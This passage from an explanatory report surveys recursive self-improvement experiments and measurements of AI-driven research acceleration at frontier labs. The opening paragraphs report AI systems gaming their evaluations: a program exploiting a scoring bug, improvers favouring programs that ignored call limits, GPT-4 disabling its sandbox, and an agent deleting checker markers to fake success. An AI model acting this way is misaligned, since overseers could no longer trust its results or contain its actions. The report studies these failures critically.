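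In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of questions. One program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which the scoring code accepted, reporting an accuracy of over 1,000%. When limits on the number of model calls weren't strictly enforced, programs that ignored them got better results, so the improver selected those programs.

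GPT-4 also switched off the "sandbox", which restricted what its code could do, in about 42 of 10,000 proposed improvements, typically with a comment that this was more efficient. A written warning didn't reduce the rate. A side experiment with the DGM was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent removed the markers that the checking program looked for, so it appeared to have solved the problem.

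In AIDE², hidden tests may have kept the system from accepting rewrites that only looked better. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the scores that the research agent could see, but not on the hidden ones. Srikanth and colleagues also checked for cheating on a new kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips. They counted a result as cheating if the code ran faster in isolation but lost most of that speedup, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The cheating rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over the human-built one is about three cases.

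The final agent had also fixed a faulty scoring script, which gave no credit for a whole set of tests if a single one failed. The fix was sensible, but it shows that the agent could change part of its own evaluation. An agent with that access could also raise its score without improving its abilities.

A hidden test can also become too easy. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, its improvement slows or stalls. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which the university developed with NVIDIA and Flower Labs, therefore improves the evaluators along with the agents. It holds the evaluators fixed while they score a set of agents so that the scores are comparable, according to University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026). This approach could keep progress going for longer, but *Trustworthy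 Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when one system sets the problems and another solves them, they can reinforce each other's mistakes. People then need an outside test to tell whether the agents have improved or the evaluators have merely come to agree with them.

### A fair test of an improver

Several papers from late 2026 converge on much the same test. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) counts self-improvement as recursive only if each updated improver produces a better system than the previous improver would have produced from the same start with the same budget. The test has five steps:

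1. Save the original improver and a later version, and prevent both from changing during the test.
2. Give both the same starting system to improve, the same base model and the same budget for computing and model calls.
3. Score the systems they produce on tasks that neither improver has seen.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.
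5. Spend the same budget on plain search, for example by asking the base model for many separate rewrites and keeping the best.

Suppose both improvers start with an agent that solves 20% of some new tasks. The original improver gets it to 30% and the later version gets it to 36%, so the recursive gain is six points. The later version's own score on the tasks is irrelevant, just as the identical scores of the two hypothetical systems in the first section couldn't show which one was speeding up.

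For the second step, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that the system being improved start with the same skills and memories in both cases, while each improver uses its own code and its own notes on how to improve things. The later improver might then do better because it has a better method or because its notes record what worked before. To tell which, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes an extra run in which the improver keeps its new code but loses its acquired knowledge. If the advantage disappears, the knowledge was responsible. Such knowledge could still speed up progress on familiar problems, but it might not help on new ones.

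Plain search is an important control because trying more things often works. In STOP, a method that made as many model calls as the budget allowed and built on the best answer scored 64%, compared with about 61% for the original improver. A self-improving system has to beat plain search to justify its extra complexity.

Weco ran part of this test, which it called the "ignition test". Both halves began with the research agent from step 47. A copy of that agent did the rewriting in one half, and Weco's human-built agent did it in the other. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

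If the final grades have a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). With three runs each, the standard error is about 0.8*s*. Each side would need 32 runs for a true difference of half a standard deviation to be twice its standard error. Judging by the eight-day experiment, a 50-step run should take around four days, so 64 runs would take about 256 days one after another. Weco could finish sooner by running many of them at once, but it would still have to pay for all 64.

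This test is also limited because Weco compared the self-improved agent with a strong human-built one, but not with the original agent from step 0. Matching an agent that took two years of human work could mean that the self-improved agent is much better than the original, or that the original would have performed equally well. Running the original agent in the outer loop would distinguish between these explanations.

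### Hyperagents and the best evidence so far

The clearest evidence of recursive gain comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the DGM, a fixed procedure written by people determines what each agent tries to improve. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing both the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes, and it can edit both. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting which AI papers conferences would accept, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. During these runs, the hyperagents added features such as a log of past scores and a memory of which changes had helped.

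Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then froze the improvers and gave them the unfamiliar job of building an agent to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the original improver had typically made no progress, while improvers from the earlier runs had produced agents with a median accuracy of 63%. To check that this came from better improving, they transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately. The improving part alone gave a gain of 62 points, and the task-solving part alone gave 10, although that figure varied widely between runs.

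This meets most of the conditions for a fair test:

| Condition | STOP | AIDE² | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and later improver compared | Yes | No, later version against a human-built agent | Yes |
| Same starting system and base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal budget | Limits on model calls | 50 rounds each | 50 rounds each |
| Results scored on unseen tasks | Yes, five tasks | No | Yes, one new subject |
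| Repeated runs | Five on the main task, but one improver on new tasks | Three on each side | Five |
| Plain search for comparison | On the main task only | No | Only the original improver |

The size of the gain is misleading, however. The original agent scored zero on the grading task because its answers weren't in the required format, not because the underlying model lacked mathematical ability. An improver that had learned to fix formatting could therefore make a huge gain quickly. The improvers may also have used different amounts of model time over the same number of rounds, since one that keeps more notes can use more time per round.

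A longer experiment suggests that the advantage was mainly a head start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the hyperagents keep changing themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that had already practiced for 100 rounds on other tasks reached 64%, while those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference small enough to be chance. If the experienced hyperagents' ability to improve had been compounding, they would probably have pulled further ahead, unless both groups were approaching the limit of what the model could do. That is possible, because a grader designed by people scored only 67% on the same test.

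Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues reviewed the wider field in September 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (not the similarly titled survey by Chen, Wang and Qu). They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. To show it, a system would have to pass the fair test several times in a row, with each new improver beating the last by enough to justify the resources used to make it.

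These experiments test only part of what a fast takeoff would need, because STOP, the DGM, AIDE² and the hyperagents all left the underlying model unchanged. A better harness can make a large difference. In programming contests, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash did better with Weco's final harness than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 did with the original harness. But on the machine-learning competitions, the final harness gave Fable 5 no clear improvement. If stronger models need less help from their harnesses, the gains from improving harnesses will tend to run out, and continued progress will depend on whether AI can help train better models.

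## How much AI research AI systems can do and already do

Tests can measure how much of the work AI can do in building a better model, but a model may do well on a test without saving anyone time. Company records of what staff delegate to AI are more relevant evidence. The best evidence would be a measurement of how much faster research goes with AI than without it, but that is also the hardest to get.

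### Time horizons and the problem of long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR hired programmers to do a set of tasks and timed them. One task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which took people about eight hours. METR then has a model try the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against the time the tasks took people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

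Anthropic reports time horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says that time horizons across the field now double about every four months, down from every seven. These three examples alone don't show that acceleration, because they amount to about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second.

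A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half the time on 12-hour jobs, so no one can count on it to finish one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the most advanced model at the time reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour and ten minutes. The 80% horizon may matter more for research that runs unattended.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest its tasks could measure. Above that point, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. Suppose a model's horizon at 80% success is a tenth of its horizon at 50%, and the ten longest tasks take 16 hours each. On the kind of curve METR uses, a model that solves seven of the ten would have a 50% horizon of about 65 hours, and one that solves eight would have a horizon of about 160 hours. A single lucky success could therefore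 look like five months of progress. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find skilled people willing to spend days or weeks on each one.

### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

Ordinary benchmarks also saturate quickly. On SWE-bench, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Scores often stop short of 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, so the last few points may depend more on the benchmark's errors than on the model's ability.

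Chan, Padarath and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Many benchmark problems come from public websites, so a model may have seen them in training. Scores can also change with the harness. Most of the problems test software engineering, while research also involves vague goals, messy feedback and coordination between projects. They conclude that rising scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but might not show how far away it still is.

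Few benchmarks test how well AI systems choose research ideas, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Predicting which idea will work better is part of a researcher's judgement, although someone else had already come up with both ideas.

### Anthropic's tests of research skills

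Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Every model in the test starts from the same code, so the rise from 3× to 52× is a fair comparison between models. It doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. As Anthropic points out, the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and engineers have already spent years speeding up the code for large training runs. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

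In a second project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom, asking them to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, reaching 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

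This is impressive, but the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working 40 hours each would have spent 80. By that count the people closed more of the gap per hour, though the first part of a gap is usually the easiest. The agents' clearer advantage is that a company can buy their work for about $22 an hour and run many of them at once. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a common problem with results from small experiments.

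Anthropic tried to test judgement more directly. It looked through real research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

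With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be a good deal smaller or larger. The choice of moments is a bigger problem, because beating researchers where they went wrong is much easier than beating them in general. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time when researchers went wrong and 20% of the time when they chose well would beat them overall only if they went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. Claude seems useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but not yet able to replace one.

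### OpenAI's index and its agents

OpenAI has published a single score for its models' ability to contribute to self-improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 57.9%, so the gap to 100% shrank by more than a quarter in one release. However, a single score can hide a weakness in one skill that limits overall progress.

OpenAI's more recent figures cover different kinds of work separately. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. If a project needed one such check and one such coding task, and success at one had no bearing on the other, the agents would complete both only about 20% of the time, so someone would usually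 have to step in.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the intern works under human direction, and some of its tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern can ask for help, which explains how it can do such tasks when agents finished only 46% of much shorter ones without help. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

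### How much of the code AI writes

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Infobae reported in October that a company securities filing put the figure above 90% for September. AI generates half of all new code at Google, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues.

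These numbers measure the share of code that AI writes, which can be high even if engineers get little more done. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 useful lines a day, as before, but now also has AI write 900 lines of experimental tools that nobody would otherwise have made. AI's share would be 90%, but the engineer's useful output might have risen only slightly. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument and includes a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

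Counting lines of code per engineer has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In the third quarter, according to the securities filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive from one quarter to the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress was only about twice as fast as before.

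The extra code does have some value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of work. More code also means more work for the people who check it, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

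Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two or three days. These are real tasks, so the results are more informative than benchmark scores. However, Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and staff may have changed what they asked it to do as they learned what it was good at.

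OpenAI measures the work it gives to agents in workdays rather than lines of code. It has reported 3.1 agent workdays, which eWeek explains as the amount of work the company hands over, not the number of researchers that agents can replace. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. A company that pays this much must expect some benefit, but the cost doesn't show how much of the agents' work anyone used.

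### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure that covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way to let the public see how far AI is building its own successors. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars:

- At AL0, AI plays no part in the work.
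- The levels in between cover AI assistance and then collaboration between people and AI.
- At AL4, AI leads. It does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.
- At AL5, AI does the work with no human involvement.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed tier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

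In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none had reached AL5. These figures are better evidence than the share of code because they also cover tasks that involve little or no coding.

A steady rise in ability could produce a jump as sudden as the one from 1% to 26%. For example, AI's contribution to different tasks might follow a bell curve, with AI leading every task above a fixed threshold. If the whole curve moved up by 1.7 standard deviations in six months, the share of tasks above the threshold would rise from 1% to 26%. Another six months at the same rate would bring it to about 85%, leaving little room for further growth. The index would seem to speed up and then slow down even though AI had improved at a constant rate. It is therefore a good measure of how much of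 the work AI has taken over, but a poor measure of whether progress is accelerating.

Claude was the judge, so 26% could be too high if it tends to overrate its own contribution. This would distort the change since February less, provided that Claude judged both months the same way and had equally good records for each. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its measurements. They could ask the people involved in a few hundred of the tasks who had been in charge, and compare the answers with Claude's.

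Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much time Claude saves. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work as before. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, since people still have to supervise it.

### What staff believe and what a stopwatch shows

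Asking users is the most direct way to learn how much time AI saves. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The estimate covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which keeps extra low-value code from inflating it. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

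In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

The trial used tools from early 2025, which are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026. The developers' tendency to overestimate the tools' effect is more likely to have lasted. They believed the tools cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25×, but they took 19% longer, an uplift of 0.84×, so they overestimated the effect by about half. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, the true figure behind their 4× estimate would be about 2.7×. But the error might have grown or shrunk as the tools improved, and nobody has run a similar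 trial inside Anthropic to check.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools, and this time the estimates showed a speedup instead of a slowdown. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although the margins of error in both groups included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial tended to miss the work where AI helped most, so METR decided to redesign it. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so trials like this, which provide the best kind of evidence, become harder to run.

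Even a reliable figure for labour uplift wouldn't settle how much faster AI improves, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40× if the observed uplift was 4×. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disagrees and guesses that about 5× would be enough. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8×.

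The next table shows what each view implies for an uplift of 4×, assuming every doubling of uplift multiplies progress by the same factor.

| View | Uplift needed to double progress | Speed of progress at 4× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 1.8× |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8× | 1.6× |
| Anthropic | about 40× | 1.3× |

If Redwood Research is right, the staff's estimate of 4× would mean that AI had already nearly doubled the pace of progress. The post's author evidently doubts the estimate, since they write in the title that they would "radically shorten" their timelines if the 4× were real. Anthropic could accept the 4× and remain calm only because it thinks progress depends so weakly on labour.

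### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Staff opinions also informed a safety decision. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the survey, and answer options that were too coarse. It also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters more when there are few answers. Even if all of 20 people say that a model can't do some job, the true share of staff who think it can might still be as high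 as 14%.

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what could happen before full automation. AI might greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, and this could also be dangerous. A survey only about whether a model can replace researchers would not detect such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. Weak evidence is a problem even when the conclusion is correct, because Anthropic might use the same kind of survey to reach the same conclusion about a later model when it is false.

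METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR based its review on a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

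### Which measurements are now public

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics to give a fuller picture. They think the metrics work best in combination, since each has weaknesses that another can make up for. Some involve tests or surveys, while others would come from records that companies already keep or could start keeping. Anthropic's September release covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. The table compares some of the proposed metrics with what Anthropic has made public.

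| Proposed metric | What it could reveal | Anthropic's public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Results for successive models |
| Staff views on productivity | Where AI helps most | Poll of 130 staff in March 2026 |
| Division of computing power | A shift towards running AI workers | One week in July 2026 |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether AI needs closer oversight | A related figure, the share of agent actions blocked in August |
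| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing work to checking it | Not in the September release |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps to set direction | Not in the September release |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Not in the September release |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Not in the September release |
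| Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom AI has in practice | Not in the September release |

One metric is rarely enough. For example, Anthropic's monitoring system stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or more than 20,000 actions, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the system missed. To find that out, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it.

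Some of the missing numbers would be easy to produce, because a company already knows what it spends on staff and computing power. If computing costs rose from 70% to 90% of its research budget, AI might be taking over more of the work, but the company might also be buying more chips for larger training runs. Reporting the computing power used to run AI workers separately from that used for training would help to distinguish these explanations. A figure for all inference wouldn't be enough, because reinforcement learning also uses inference to generate many attempts at each task. A single week of data can't show a trend, so Anthropic would need to publish these figures regularly.

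Companies may be reluctant to tell competitors how they divide their resources. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report these figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outside reviewers could also examine them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment drew on Anthropic's records of staffing and training compute.

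The most informative proposal may be to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people and AI working together on the same research tasks. Anthropic's code-speed test compares Claude with a person but not with a mixed team. If mixed teams did much better than AI alone, people would still be contributing something that AI lacked. If AI alone did as well as mixed teams across many kinds of research, including choosing what to study, a company could take its researchers out of the process without slowing down.

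## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

A company can hand a large share of its research to AI without improving its models any faster. If the pace does change, test scores over time should show it. Finding out whether AI caused the change would require comparing the company with the same company working without AI, and no such comparison exists. Estimating the cause therefore takes much more judgement than estimating the pace.

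The best public evidence on both questions comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The main figure METR could publish is the slope of a line on a capabilities index.

### How a capabilities index measures a change of pace

Because models outgrow single benchmarks so quickly, the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them into one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. Together they predict the model's score:

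score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the recorded scores. A model from 2022 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models released between them took both older and newer tests, so all of them can be placed on one scale. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-3.5 scores about 119 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores about 154.

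The scale is least reliable at the top, where the newest models are and where a recent speed-up would appear. With a steepness of 0.1, a model that moves from 10 to 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty raises its score from 73% to 88%, but one that moves from 40 to 50 points above raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A few errors in the answer key could hide the smaller gain.

To estimate a change of pace, researchers plot the best models' scores against their release dates and fit two straight lines that meet at a break. They can find the break by trying every possible date and keeping the one that fits best. If scores rose by 15 points a year before the break and 30 a year after it, the pace has doubled.

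Whether progress appears to have sped up depends on the scale used to score the models as well as on the models themselves. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 115 and 145. The gain in the second year is 30 points, twice the gain in the first. But the difficulty of the hardest tests is an estimate, and a researcher who assumed that those tests were closer together in difficulty might score the third model at 130. The models would still rank in the same order, but the gain would be 15 points in both years, which shows no speed-up.

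### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

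The data included scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try those models itself, but it could date each one by the day most of Anthropic's employees gained access. Those dates are useful because a model can help build its successor before the public sees it, and some models are never released.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

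METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the matter, but without it outsiders can't judge which interpretation is best.

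### An estimate of about two

On AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did earlier. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the period "between October 2023 and October 2025".

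The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the individual models' scores. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which could make 1.4 too low.

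Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their judgement rested partly on the redacted evidence. A speed-up looks likely from the public figures alone, but they give little reason to prefer an estimate of 2 times to one of 1.5.

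Anthropic's published estimates were only a little lower. Mowshowitz notes that, about six weeks before METR's report, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model. It gave a figure of about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the causes multiply, AI's 80% share of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else contributes a factor of about 1.15. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also put AI's contribution at 1.7, well above what their forecasts had led them to expect three months earlier.

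Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to any speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found that a third researcher's "favored interpretation" appears in the published report only as a redacted non-AI factor, so outsiders can't examine it.

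#### Reasoning models

The best-documented alternative explanation for the speedup is a new way of training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. The April date is an approximate match, since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, didn't come out until September.

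The acceleration of 2024 was really OpenAI's, according to nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2024. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores for individual models fit the first part of this account:

| Developer | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
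|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (January 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 10.4 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 |

These slopes are rough, because the early scores have margins of around ten points or more and each slope depends on which models begin and end it. Starting OpenAI's earlier period with GPT-4 in March 2023 would lower its earlier pace to 2.2 points a year and raise its acceleration from 1.7-fold to eightfold.

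nostalgebraist asks why anyone should attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents when OpenAI had a similar one before agents were any good. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. In that case each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. One difficulty is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its own break. The explanation works only if Anthropic took that long to apply the method on a large scale, which is possible.

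A year of noisy scores isn't enough to decide between the two explanations, but future scores could help. If a new training method caused the break, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line until the method stops producing gains, as OpenAI's did. If AI labour caused it, the line should get steeper as the models improve. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the break, while dprkay suspects that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2.

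The speed-up would still be relevant to a takeoff even if AI labour didn't cause it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that in that case the same research effort must now be yielding more progress than it used to, which would make future AI labour more valuable too.

#### Larger models and more compute

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, began a new family of models above Anthropic's Opus line. If the new models differ mainly in size, they would raise scores once without changing the pace of progress. Suppose scores ordinarily rise 15 points a year and a larger model adds 8 points once. Scores would rise 23 points that year, which would look like progress at about 1.5 times the usual pace, but they would rise only 15 points the next year.

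Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models alone, though he was always sceptical of it. It doesn't fit the unreleased models, whose scores continued to rise faster than the old trend. But there may have been both a one-time jump and a lasting speedup. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope, and the data fitted quite well when the new slope was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from Mythos raised that to 1.69. On this reading, part of the apparent doubling came from the jump, but Anthropic has still sped up considerably.

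METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs have kept growing, but compute was also growing during the earlier trend, so it could explain a departure from that trend only if its growth had sped up. dprkay wonders whether METR has ruled out compute only as a cause of the steeper slope, in which case a larger model could still have caused a single jump.

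#### Tuning to benchmarks

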